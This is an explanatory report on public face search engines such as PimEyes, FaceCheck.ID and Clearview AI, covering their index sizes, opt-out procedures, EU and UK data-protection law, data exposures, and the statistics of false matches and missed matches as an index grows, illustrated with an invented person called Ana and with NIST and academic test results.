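| Date | PimEyes | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100 million faces | – |
| 2019 | 500 million faces | – |
| March–April 2020 | 900 million faces | 3 billion images |
| 2022 | at most 2.1 billion faces | more than 20 billion images |
| May–July 2025 | 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" | more than 60 billion images |
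| August 2026 | more than 10 billion images | – |

Laufer and Meineck collected the PimEyes figures up to 2020, and Bellingcat reports the 2022 figure. The 2025 figure comes from Biometric Update's interview with PimEyes's director, Giorgi Gobronidze. The Clearview figures come from Fortune (2020), Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* and, for 2025, Vlačihová. FaceCheck.ID gives no total on its home page.

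The numbers are hard to compare because the companies count different things. A group photo is one image but may contain ten faces, and the same publicity portrait may appear on a hundred pages. PimEyes' apparent growth from 3.5 billion to more than 10 billion in about a year may partly reflect a change in what it counts.

The engines also search different parts of the web and have different rules on who may use them.

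| | PimEyes | FaceCheck.ID | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated sources | Public websites, including news sites, blogs, wedding galleries and pornography | News, blogs, mugshots, sex offender pages, video | News sites, mugshots, public registers, video |
| Social networks | Excluded, according to the company | Included | Included |
| Users | Anyone, with a subscription for full results | Anyone, with paid credits for more results | Police, government and intelligence agencies |

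Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ethical use of facial recognition search site* gives some of the sources PimEyes uses. FaceCheck.ID lists its sources on its home page, *Find People Online by Photo*. Clearview's sources include news media and mugshot websites, according to its description on Police1.

PimEyes probably hasn't always kept to its rule on social networks. In 2020, Laufer and Meineck found content from Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and VK in its results, and saved screenshots with direct links. PimEyes replied that it didn't scrape any social media sites. Clearview's customers haven't always been limited to public agencies either. Fortune reported in 2020 that they had included Walmart and the NBA.

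PimEyes' rules for users also conflict with its advertising. In a letter to Gobronidze, US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote that the company's terms strictly prohibit searches for other people. Yet its home page offers the service to private investigators and security teams, and its top plan includes 500 alerts for new photos. Blackburn wrote the letter after activists used PimEyes to identify at least 20 officers of the US immigration agency ICE.

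Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (2023) reported that PimEyes began blocking searches for children's faces in October 2023, except by human rights organisations. Blocking searches doesn't necessarily keep children's photos out of the index. FaceCheck.ID says it trained its AI not to index children's faces. Both approaches depend on software that estimates age from a face, so they are likely to make mistakes with teenagers.

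An empty result may therefore mean only that the engine never indexed the right page, for example because Ana's friend posted the wedding photo on Facebook. PimEyes sometimes finds a photo on the day it indexes it, but it may not index the photo until long after publication, so Bellingcat advises investigators to repeat a search during a long investigation.

### Opting out

People can ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results, but they have to send it a photo of their face and an identity document. Blackburn objected that this requires people to hand over sensitive information to protect it. The Cook County State's Attorney's Office (2024), which covers Chicago, advises people to hide their name on the document, because PimEyes' privacy policy says everything except the photo should be anonymised.

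PimEyes needs Ana's face to opt her out because its index has no names to look up. It presumably has to store an embedding of her face and hide any future result that is similar enough. With the invented scores from earlier, hiding everything at 70 or above would remove the wedding photo, which scored 74. A threshold of 60 would also remove the lookalike, who hasn't opted out, and a threshold of 80 would leave the wedding photo in the results.

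In June 2020, PimEyes confirmed that it would remove a photo of one of the two journalists investigating it, but the photo stayed in the results. The company told the journalists that its removal function worked properly. Even a successful opt-out leaves the photo on the original website and in other companies' indexes. FaceCheck.ID has its own removal form, so Ana would have to repeat the process there.

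### Why the law treats face embeddings differently

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data, which it defines as data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and can uniquely identify them. Vlačihová explains that a photo becomes biometric data only when an algorithm extracts a face embedding from it. Companies may not use biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

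A perceptual hash of Ana's portrait can't connect her to the wedding photo, so it usually falls outside the definition. It could still be ordinary personal data if a company stored it with her name.

PimEyes has offered two legal defences. In 2020, its founders argued that the service didn't identify anyone because it didn't attach names to faces. Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, disagreed and said the company needed the express consent of everyone in its index. In 2025, Gobronidze told Biometric Update that PimEyes didn't process biometric data at all. He said it compared photos by features such as geometric shapes, colour, contrast and focal length, and that biometric processing on such a scale would use as much energy as a small city.

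Gobronidze's account is hard to believe. Colour and focal length couldn't have connected the Frankfurt banker's profile picture to a party snapshot from eight years earlier, and PimEyes' home page advertises "advanced face recognition technology". The energy argument fails too. In 2015, Wang and colleagues took 0.05 seconds to detect a face, align it and compute its embedding on one graphics card. At that speed, a hundred cards could process 3.5 billion faces in about three weeks, using roughly as much power as ten electric kettles.

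Regulators have nevertheless done little about PimEyes. The UK's data protection authority opened a case in 2022 and later dropped it, and in July 2025 the proceedings in Baden-Württemberg were on hold. Regulators have been tougher on Clearview, though with limited effect. Italy and Greece each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the UK fined it 7.5 million pounds. Clearview was still fighting the UK fine in October 2026, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). It argues that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour, which matters because UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company that does.

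### The EU ban on untargeted scraping

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR and bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It shouldn't affect a copy search such as TinEye, which also collects pictures from across the web but doesn't build a face recognition database from them.

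Each member state must appoint an authority to enforce the ban, and Germany named its Federal Network Agency only in summer 2026. Köver reports that the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes by 13 October 2026. It could open an investigation without a complaint and demand documents from the company to establish whether the ban applies. The agency declined to comment on current or planned proceedings.

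Köver thinks PimEyes very likely uses the banned technology. But the ban would not apply if a regulator accepted Gobronidze's claim that the "photographic indexes" aren't a face recognition database.

### What happens to uploaded photos

Anyone who searches for a face also gives the company a photo of it. PimEyes says on its home page that it never stores uploads and discards searches after returning the results. Elsewhere it has said that it deletes uploaded pictures within 48 hours, a claim that Bellingcat could not verify. To send alerts about new photos of a face, the company must keep at least an embedding of that face.

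Users often can't find out who receives their photos. Silverman (2025), in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, found that some of the nine services would not name their owners. Only three, including PimEyes, answered the full questionnaire.

In 2026, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than 9 million image files, about 450 gigabytes, that anyone could open without logging in. They belonged to ClarityCheck, a US-registered company that offers to identify people from a photo. Bada (2026) notes in *9 millions de photos exposées* that the company had promised a "private and secure" search. Fowler found the files' address in the website's code. ClarityCheck disputed that the files were public, because no search engine listed the address. According to Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, the company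 restricted access only after the magazine WIRED contacted it in July, despite earlier warnings from Fowler.

ClarityCheck says it doesn't use face recognition, but that made no difference to the exposure, since users upload the same photo for a copy search as for a face search. The company asks users to confirm that they have the right to upload a picture, but as Arntz points out, a checkbox can't stop anyone from lying. Some of the exposed photos may therefore show people who had never heard of ClarityCheck.

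## Similarity scores, thresholds and the size of the index

In the invented example, Ana's wedding photo scores 0.74 against her portrait and the lookalike scores 0.66. A threshold of 0.70 separates the two, but no threshold could do that for everyone. Two photos of one person taken years apart may score below 0.66, and some pairs of strangers score above 0.74. The engine's operator has to decide how many wrong faces to accept to find more of the right ones, and that decision gets harder as the index grows.

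### Four error rates

The international standard for testing such systems, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines two error rates for single comparisons and two for whole searches.

| Rate | What the tester counts | What makes it an error |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons between different people | The score is at or above the threshold |
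| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons between photos of one person | The score is below the threshold |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people absent from the index | The search returns at least one match |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for people present in the index | The search fails to return them |

A search that returns one wrong face and a search that returns 500 count equally towards the FPIR. The standard defines a separate measure, selectivity, as the average number of faces returned when the person is absent. According to the standard, the FPIR is meaningless for an engine that always shows a fixed number of results, because every search for an absent person would count as an error.

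The FNIR also counts misses that aren't caused by low scores. If an engine shows only its top 20 results and Ana's wedding photo comes 21st, the search has missed her even if the photo passed the threshold. Query photos in which the software can't find a usable face also add to the FNIR, although they don't count towards the FNMR. If this happens with 2% of query photos, the FNMR is 10% and each person has one photo in the index, the FNIR is about 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%. Someone with 20 photos online is easier to find, because the engine has 20 chances to match one.

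An invented test shows what happens when the threshold moves. Ten of the pairs tested are two photos of the same person, and they score 0.91, 0.85, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.35. Another 1,000 pairs are photos of two different people. The four highest scores among them are 0.66, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.36, and the rest are below 0.30.

| Threshold | False matches | FMR | Misses | FNMR |
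|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 3 of 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Moving the threshold far enough can reduce either error rate to zero, so quoting one without the other is uninformative. NIST therefore compares search algorithms by fixing the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and reporting how many people each one misses.

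False matches can still happen at 0.70, despite the 0% in the last row. Under the standard's "rule of 3", if a test finds no errors in *n* independent comparisons, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.3%, which would allow 30 million false matches in an index of 10 billion faces.

### From one comparison to 10 billion

Aware's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for users of the company's biometric software, suggests starting with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. That is reasonable when a system checks one face against one stored record. A search of 10 billion faces at the same rate would produce about a million false matches.

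The FMR also gives an estimate of the FPIR. If a comparison with a stranger has a probability FMR of producing a false match, it has a probability 1 − FMR of not producing one. When N comparisons are independent, the probability that none of them produces a false match is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one is whatever remains:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The expected number of false matches per search is N × FMR. When that product is well below 1, it also closely approximates the FPIR, as NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains. The table applies the formula to three index sizes.

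| FMR | FPIR, 1,000 faces | FPIR, 1 million faces | FPIR, 10 billion faces | Expected false matches, 10 billion faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01 |

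At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search of 10 billion faces would return about 10,000 strangers along with Ana's wedding photo. At one in 10 billion, it would return one false match on average. Some searches would return two or three and others none, so the chance of at least one is 63%. To limit false matches to one in a hundred searches for people who aren't in the index, the engine needs an FMR of one in a trillion.

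The same arithmetic can give the largest index a threshold will support. At an FMR of one in a million, an engine can search only about 10,000 faces before the FPIR exceeds 1%. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) derives a similar limit, the "critical population size", for attackers who try to pass as any person in a database.

A larger index also makes the right photo less likely to rank first, whatever the threshold. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2020) simulated people described by ten numbers each. The right person ranked first in about 58% of searches when the index held 1,000 people, but in below 15% when it held 64,000. This share fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the index doubled, while the one-to-one error rates barely changed. They checked their results with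 FaceNet embeddings of police photos of 13,004 people.

That straight line can't extend to the whole web, since it would reach zero at around 250,000 people. Friedman and colleagues also found that describing each person with more numbers could offset the decline. A modern network with 512 numbers per face should do much better than their simulation, but a larger index still has more faces that could rank above the correct match.

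### When comparisons are not independent

The formula assumes that each face in the index has an independent chance of a false match, but many of the faces on the web belong to the same people. Suppose 10 billion photos show a billion people, ten photos each, and a stranger who matches Ana in one photo matches her in all ten. At an FMR of one in 10 billion, a search still returns one false match on average, but the false matches come in groups of ten and appear in about 9.5% of searches rather than 63%. Real photos of a lookalike vary more than this example assumes, so the true share of searches with a false match probably lies between those two figures.

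The number of false matches also depends on who is in the index. Women of Ana's age and background are more likely than other people to match her falsely. Suppose a billion of the faces belong to such women, with an FMR of one in a billion against Ana, and the other nine billion have an FMR of one in 100 billion. The first group contributes 1 expected false match and everyone else contributes 0.09. If the engine replaced a billion of the other faces with faces of women like Ana, her expected false matches would nearly double, though the index would be the same size. NIST gives a version of the formula that adds the contributions from each group.

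Close relatives are an extreme case. According to ISO/IEC, three or four births in every thousand produce identical twins. Tests often leave twins out when calculating the false match rate (FMR), but a web crawler does not exclude them.

Some search algorithms don't fit the formula for another reason. Most compute a separate score for each face and compare it with the threshold, but NIST found that a significant minority adjust the highest scores so that the FPIR stays constant as the index grows. Such an engine then misses more people, because similar strangers increasingly push the right person out of the results. An engine that opens only some of its inverted lists also makes fewer comparisons than the number used in the formula. This probably removes few false matches, since the faces most like the query tend to be in the lists it opens.

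Test results reproduced in the standard show that the formula was approximately right for at least one face recognition system, with between 16,000 and 691,282 people in its index. PimEyes advertises 10 billion images, which would be more than 14,000 times the size of the largest index tested, so the figures for a web search are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### The best match among 2 million strangers

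Dai and colleagues measured how high similarity scores between strangers can get when a network compares many faces. They trained a large transformer network, ViT-L, on WebFace42M, the collection of about 2 million celebrities. The cosine similarity between a typical pair of strangers was almost exactly 0.

They then took 4,000 people from the collection, hid each person's own entry, and searched for the closest face among the remaining 2 million or so. The median score for the closest stranger was 0.31, and in one search in twenty it was above 0.36. The invented score of 0.30 between Ana's portrait and the face swap, which looked high for two unrelated women, would therefore be an ordinary top result in a search of this size.

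Even 0.31 is probably too low for a private person, because ViT-L had learned during training to separate these faces. An independent network not trained on WebFace42M gave a median best score of 0.40 in the same kind of search. Each network has its own scale, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the November 2026 study was designed to measure how much training on the test faces distorts the results.

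The researchers tested ViT-L on another celebrity collection, MS1MV3, using up to four photos of each of its 93,431 people. Most of these people were probably in WebFace42M too. To find them, they used the independent network and set its threshold so that it would flag only one in a thousand people known to be absent. They removed everyone it flagged, merged duplicate entries, and tested the same ViT-L on the 10,102 people who remained.

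| FMR | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, after removing people seen in training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

A smaller test set can't explain the change. In 20 random samples of the same size, the FNMR at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%. Removing the familiar faces also increased misses in two other networks, by factors of about 11 and 7.

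False matches come mostly from a small number of strangers who look very similar. For 99.9% of pairs of strangers, similarity scores were nearly identical whether or not the network had been trained on those people. But one in a million pairs scored above 0.31 among people in the training set, and above 0.53 among people outside it. Training had lowered the scores of the most easily confused celebrities, which it could not do for people outside the training set.

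Those rare pairs determine the threshold for an FMR of one in a million. Removing the familiar people raised the threshold from 0.34 to 0.53, so many more same-person pairs fell below it. The unfamiliar people were also somewhat harder to recognise. Their FNMR would have been 4.72% at the old threshold. The higher threshold accounts for the rest of the rise to 19.14%.

The 19.14% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 15.8% to 23.8%. Some of the high-scoring "strangers" may also be one celebrity listed under two names, because the researchers merged duplicates only above a score of 0.70. If so, the true threshold and miss rate would be lower. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute, and it matters for Ana, who is very unlikely to be among the celebrities in a training set. If the formula holds, a search of 2 million unfamiliar faces has about an 86% chance of finding at least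 one stranger who scores above 0.53.

#### Matches to blank pictures

The researchers also found false matches that didn't involve a lookalike. They searched WebFace42M for people in the IJB-C benchmark and flagged 510 of them as likely to be present. An annotator inspected 100 of the flagged matches. In 42, the training picture had no usable face because it was a blank crop, a single colour or badly blurred.

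A network produces an embedding for any image it receives, even an empty square. Evidently some embeddings of faceless images lie close to those of many real faces. Pictures with no discernible face were the best match for 34.5% of the flagged people, although they made up 3.3% of the records. Thirty records accounted for 184 of the 510 flags.

A web index could collect such records whenever the face detector makes a mistake. Blank results would be harmless, because a user could dismiss them at a glance. A blurred face is more troublesome, because a user who hopes to find Ana might well think it is her.

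### Testing for errors this rare

To measure an error rate, a tester needs some errors to count. The "rule of ten", common in computer vision, requires enough comparisons to expect at least ten false matches. Measuring a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million therefore requires at least 10 million comparisons between different people.

Comparing every person in a group with every other person gives the most comparisons for the fewest people. A group of G people contains G × (G − 1) / 2 pairs, so 4,473 people provide just over 10 million. The first two rows of this table use Dai and colleagues' figures, and the last two extend their formula to the rates a web-scale index would need.

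| FMR to verify | Stranger pairs needed | People needed | Expected false matches per search of 10 billion faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 4,473 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 billion | 44,722 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100 billion | about 447,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion | about 4.5 million | 0.01 |

These are minimum numbers. A stricter convention, the "rule of 30", requires 30 errors, which raises the last figure to about 7.7 million people. The pairs also aren't fully independent, because one person with a common type of face may cause several of the false matches. IJB-C has 3,531 people and about 6.2 million pairs of them, but the researchers estimate that at an FMR of one in a million, those pairs are equivalent to only 2.7 million independent comparisons. Published results often include that FMR, even though a tester should expect fewer than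 three independent false matches there.

Verifying a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10 billion with fully independent comparisons would require 200 billion people, more than twenty times the number alive, because each person could appear in only one comparison.

Mislabelled photos can push the threshold too high. In the uncleaned MS1MV3 test, one picture appeared under two names, so a pair counted as two different people scored 1.00. At the threshold needed for a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100 million, the network would have missed 99.99% of same-person pairs. Merging duplicates lowered the share missed to 33.54%.

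Dai and colleagues also built a test that could measure an FMR of one in 100 million. They took an ArcFace network trained on MS1MV3, removed the people in MS1MV3 from WebFace42M, and sampled 150,000 of the people who were left. The network missed 6.55% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in 10,000, 18.52% at one in a million and 45.36% at one in 100 million. (They counted two strangers as a false match if any of 16 comparisons between their photos reached the threshold, which is stricter than counting each comparison separately.)

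These results depended heavily on the choice of photos. When the researchers used the first four photos listed for each person instead of four at random, the FNMR at one in a million fell from 18.52% to 0.85%, while the threshold hardly changed. The first few photos of a celebrity tend to look more alike, perhaps because they come from the same event or publicity shoot. Ana's two photos, taken eight years apart, are more like the randomly chosen ones.

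Computer-generated faces are a poor substitute for real ones, though they would be much easier to collect in large numbers. On a synthetic set, the same network missed 66.12% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in a million. The researchers drew their 150,000 real people from a pool of about 1.1 million. By the rule of ten, the full pool has enough pairs to test an FMR of one in 10 billion, but not one in a trillion.

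### What a score of 90 means

Face search engines do not show users these error rates. FaceCheck.ID gives each result a score out of 100 and explains the scale on its home page.

| FaceCheck.ID's label | Score |
|---|---|
| Weak | 50–69 |
| Uncertain | 70–82 |
| Confident | 83–89 |
| Certain | 90–100 |

The page doesn't say that a score of 90 means a 90% chance that the two photos show the same person, and it gives no error rate for any of the four bands. Just above the scale, it warns that many unrelated people look alike and that nobody should rely on a face search alone. Bellingcat gives investigators the same advice, although its guide calls the number a "certainty score".

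The company normally calculates the displayed score from a similarity such as a cosine, and it can choose how to convert that similarity into points. One service might show a cosine of 0.50 as 50 and another might show it as 90, but both would list the results in the same order. SAFR's *How do I interpret the % match*, a help page for another face recognition product, describes a scale on which scores can exceed 100%, so those scores can't be probabilities.

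Even the underlying cosine similarity has no fixed meaning, because the threshold for a given false match rate depends on the network. Dai and colleagues warn that the threshold also changes with the face detector and crop size. A 90 from one engine is therefore not comparable with an 85 from another.

A higher score does not always mean a much safer match. Among the flagged people from IJB-C, the annotator could judge 13 matches with a cosine between 0.55 and 0.60, and 9 of them showed the same person. Above 0.80, 7 of the 9 judgeable matches did. These samples are too small to give exact rates, but the cosine was clearly not the probability that two photos showed the same person.

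A company can give its scores a precise meaning by linking them to the FMR. Aware's *Comparison Scores* defines a score *s* so that the FMR is 1 in 10^*s*. A score of 4 means one in 10,000 comparisons between strangers would score at least as high. For searches, the software subtracts the base-10 logarithm of the index size. In an index of 10 billion, a score of 12 becomes 12 − 10 = 2, which corresponds to an FPIR of about one in 100.

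This is much more informative than a score out of 100, but Aware misinterprets it. Dividing the index size by 10 to the power *s* estimates how often a search for someone who isn't in the index produces such a score. With a million faces and a score of 7, that gives 10%. Aware says the result estimates the likelihood that an accepted match is false. But if nobody the users search for is in the index, all the matches are false, whatever their scores, and if everyone is there with clear photos, nearly all the top matches may be right.

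### Whether the person is in the index

Bayes' rule combines the error rates with the chance that the person was in the index to begin with. Let *p* be that chance, *h* the share of searches for indexed people that return them with a score of 90 or more, and *f* the share of searches for absent people that return a stranger with such a score. The probability that a result scoring 90 or more shows the right person is then:

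Probability = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose *h* is 60% and *f* is 2%, which would be excellent for a web-scale index. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the engine returns nothing above 90 when it misses an indexed person. The table shows the results of 10,000 searches.

| Chance that the person is indexed | Right person, score 90+ | Stranger, score 90+ | Results that are right |
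|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,400 | 20 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 100 | 96.8% |
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 76.9% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 23.3% |

The engine, the threshold and the displayed score are the same in every row. The first row applies to a journalist who searches for a well-known politician and can expect almost every strong match to be right. The last row may apply to someone who searches for a private person with hardly any public photos, in which case most strong matches show strangers.

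Adding faces to the index changes both *p* and *f*. If the index grows tenfold and the threshold stays the same, *f* rises from 2% to about 18%, according to the formula for independent comparisons. For a person whose chance of being indexed remains 10%, the share of right results falls from 77% to 27%. If the new pages double that chance to 20%, the share is 45%, still well below the original 77%. The company could raise the threshold to lower *f*, but it would then miss more of the people who are in the index.

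*p* is the hardest number to supply. The engine can't determine whether Ana is in the index, because it stores faces without reliable names, and the user often doesn't know either. Without *p*, publishing *h* and *f* for each band of scores wouldn't be enough to show a user how likely a particular match is to be right.

### Chance matches between image fingerprints

The same formula applies to a search for copies, with pictures in place of faces. Suppose a 64-bit hash behaves like 64 coin tosses, and the engine accepts any picture whose hash differs from the query's by at most 10 bits. About one in 100 million unrelated pictures would match by chance. In an index of 10 billion pictures, each search would return about 100 unrelated pictures.

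A longer hash almost eliminates this problem. With PDQ's 256 bits and its usual distance limit of 31, the expected number of random matches in 10 billion pictures is far below a billionth of a billionth. That limit is about 12 standard deviations below the average distance between unrelated Flickr photos, but most resized or recompressed copies fall well within it.

Matches are much harder to separate from non-matches when the images are faces. After alignment, every crop has two eyes, a nose and a mouth in nearly the same places, so the network has to tell people apart by the remaining differences. It must also recognise a person after eight years of ageing, whereas a recompressed copy keeps the same underlying picture. Close lookalikes are also much more common than a bell curve would predict. Among the unfamiliar people in Dai and colleagues' test, one in a thousand stranger pairs scored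 above 0.15. If the scores followed a bell curve, one in a million would score above about 0.23, but the measured figure was 0.53.

Copy searches lose this advantage when the copies are heavily edited. Trimming 5% from every side of a photo changes its PDQ hash by 83 bits on average. An engine would have to raise the limit to about 85 bits to catch a typical copy cropped this way, and each search of an index of 10 billion pictures would then return roughly 400 chance matches.

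Networks trained to find copies handle trimming better, but they need strict thresholds too. The product-photo benchmark's strict setting allows one false match in ten million comparisons. At that rate, a search of TinEye's 77.6 billion images would return about 7,760 false matches. Many would probably be template pictures like the phone cases, and a larger index is likely to contain more of those.

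## Measured accuracy and the conditions that lower it

The most reliable public measurements of face search come from NIST. Companies send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on large, secret collections of mugshots, visa photos and border photos. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains the one-to-many test, which measures both misses and false positives.

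NIST scores misses in two ways. In the rank-based score, a search succeeds if the right person comes first, however low the similarity score. This suits a police investigation, where someone reviews the candidates. In the threshold-based score, that person's similarity score must also reach a threshold that keeps false positives rare, which suits an automatic boarding gate. A web face search is closer to the police investigation, since the user looks through a list of faces, but the user often has no other evidence about who the person is.

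### Results on police mugshots

The best software has made very few errors on front-on mugshots for years. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in early 2023, software from the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of mugshots correctly in the 12-million-person test. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people when the match threshold was set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%.

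The best software today is probably at least as good. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the test data rather than the software. NIST (2021) found that its frontal mugshot sets included profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the suspect. Removing some of these pictures lowered the miss rate of every algorithm. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), a developer at the face recognition company ROC, asks whether the ten best algorithms all fail on the same pairs of mugshots. If they do, the labels on those photos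 may be wrong.

In the talk *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) lists very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury as the main remaining sources of error. Many searches with difficult photos don't fail completely. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the software often found the right person but gave the match a weak score. A service that hides weak results would lose many of those matches.

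### Why a web search is harder

NIST's mugshot index holds about 26 million images of 12 million people, according to Pangelinan and colleagues, while PimEyes advertises more than 10 billion images. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that NIST limits the false positive identification rate to 0.3% in its mugshot ranking. An engine that used the same software and threshold on 10 billion faces would search about 830 times as many faces as there are people in NIST's index. If the comparisons were independent, each search would return an average of 2.5 strangers.

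Police photographers have suspects face the camera in even light against a plain background, and no one controlled those conditions for Ana's wedding photo. NIST also knows which people are in its index, so its miss rates don't include people whose photos the engine never collected.

Public face search engines may not use software as good as the best in NIST's tests. Companies choose whether to submit their software, and the bad publicity from a low ranking could discourage some from doing so.

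The images in NIST's video tests are closer to ordinary web pictures. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best software of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage. The software tried to match people in each video to still photos or, in some cases, a mixture of photos and video. The third column shows how many false positives the researchers allowed across all the footage.

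| Footage | People in the index | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| News video of celebrities | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The best software missed almost nobody in the boarding gate test, even though that test had 51 times as many people in its index as the news video test and a much stricter limit on false positives. Hom and colleagues explain that celebrities in news footage often have their heads turned well to the side, and that the photos in the news video index were unposed too. Turned heads and unposed photos are both common on the web, so the news video test's miss rate of 20% is probably a better guide to a search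 for Ana than the boarding gate test's 0.15%, although a sharp still photo should be easier to match than a video.

### The Caltech test of five cloud services

In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) used photos from the web to test five commercial face recognition services in the cloud: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram. Companies send these services pairs of faces and get back a score for each pair, so the test measured one-to-one matching, not searches of a large index. NIST doesn't test cloud services, so this was the first public comparison of its kind.

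The team started with the names of 80 celebrities, ten from each of eight demographic groups, and 2,755 athletes from the Tokyo Olympics. A script looked up each name in Google's image and news searches and collected about 5,000 celebrity pictures and 223,000 athlete pictures. It used only recently published pictures, to reduce the chance that the services had trained on them.

A search for a name also returns pictures of other people, and typically only 20% to 80% of the faces belong to the right person. To sort them automatically, the researchers used the services' similarity scores. Pictures of the same athlete tend to score highly against each other and form a cluster, while a coach or rival who appears once matches nothing else. The method treats the largest cluster as the athlete and combines the five services' results by majority vote.

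The services being tested help to produce the automatic labels used to measure their accuracy, which could bias the results. To check, one researcher labelled every face by hand, which took 200 hours. The error rates from the automatic labels closely matched those from the manual ones. Both sets of labels also showed that the services' accuracy varied across demographic groups and was lower for Asian women in particular.

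The pictures were easier than a random sample from the web, because the researchers kept only those in which every service found exactly one face. That left 2,200 of the celebrity pictures and 58,600 of the athlete pictures. The rule excluded group photos, like the one of Ana with nine other wedding guests, and pictures in which the face was too blurred or turned too far for one of the services to detect.

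### What is known about public engines

In August 2026, PimEyes advertised accuracy figures of 99.5% and 98% on its home page. Neither means much without separate rates for misses and false matches.

What 99.5% means depends on what PimEyes counted. If it is the share of comparisons that the software gets right, the other 0.5% could amount to 50 million false matches in an index of 10 billion faces. If it is the share of indexed people that a search finds, it would be close to the best results on mugshots, and hard to believe for party snapshots. It could also be a score on a standard set of photo pairs, which would be unremarkable, since Google's FaceNet reached 99.63% on the LFW news photos in 2015.

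There appears to be no controlled study of PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID or any similar public engine. The evidence comes mostly from journalists who searched for themselves or their colleagues.

In the most informative trial, from 2022, PimEyes found photos of all 12 New York Times journalists tested. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Journalists also tend to have more photos online than most people, which gives the engine more chances to find one, and finding some photos of each person is much easier than finding all of them. Because all 12 were in the index, the trial couldn't measure how often PimEyes returns a stranger when the person isn't in it.

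A proper study would need two groups of volunteers, one with known photos in the index and one with none. The second group would be hard to assemble because the researchers would have to be sure that nobody had ever posted a public photo showing any of them, even in the background.

Without such a study, the best guide is general research on what makes face recognition fail. Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the index, the indexed photo isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has few quality problems. He adds exceptions for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences. A PimEyes user can judge the quality of the query photo but usually can't check the other conditions.

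### Blur, low resolution and a fixed threshold

A small or blurred face usually scores lower against other photos of the same person. In July 2026, Pangelinan and colleagues measured how badly this affects a system whose threshold was set for sharp photos. They also tested a method without a threshold, which runs the search with ten networks and accepts the top result only if all ten agree on it.

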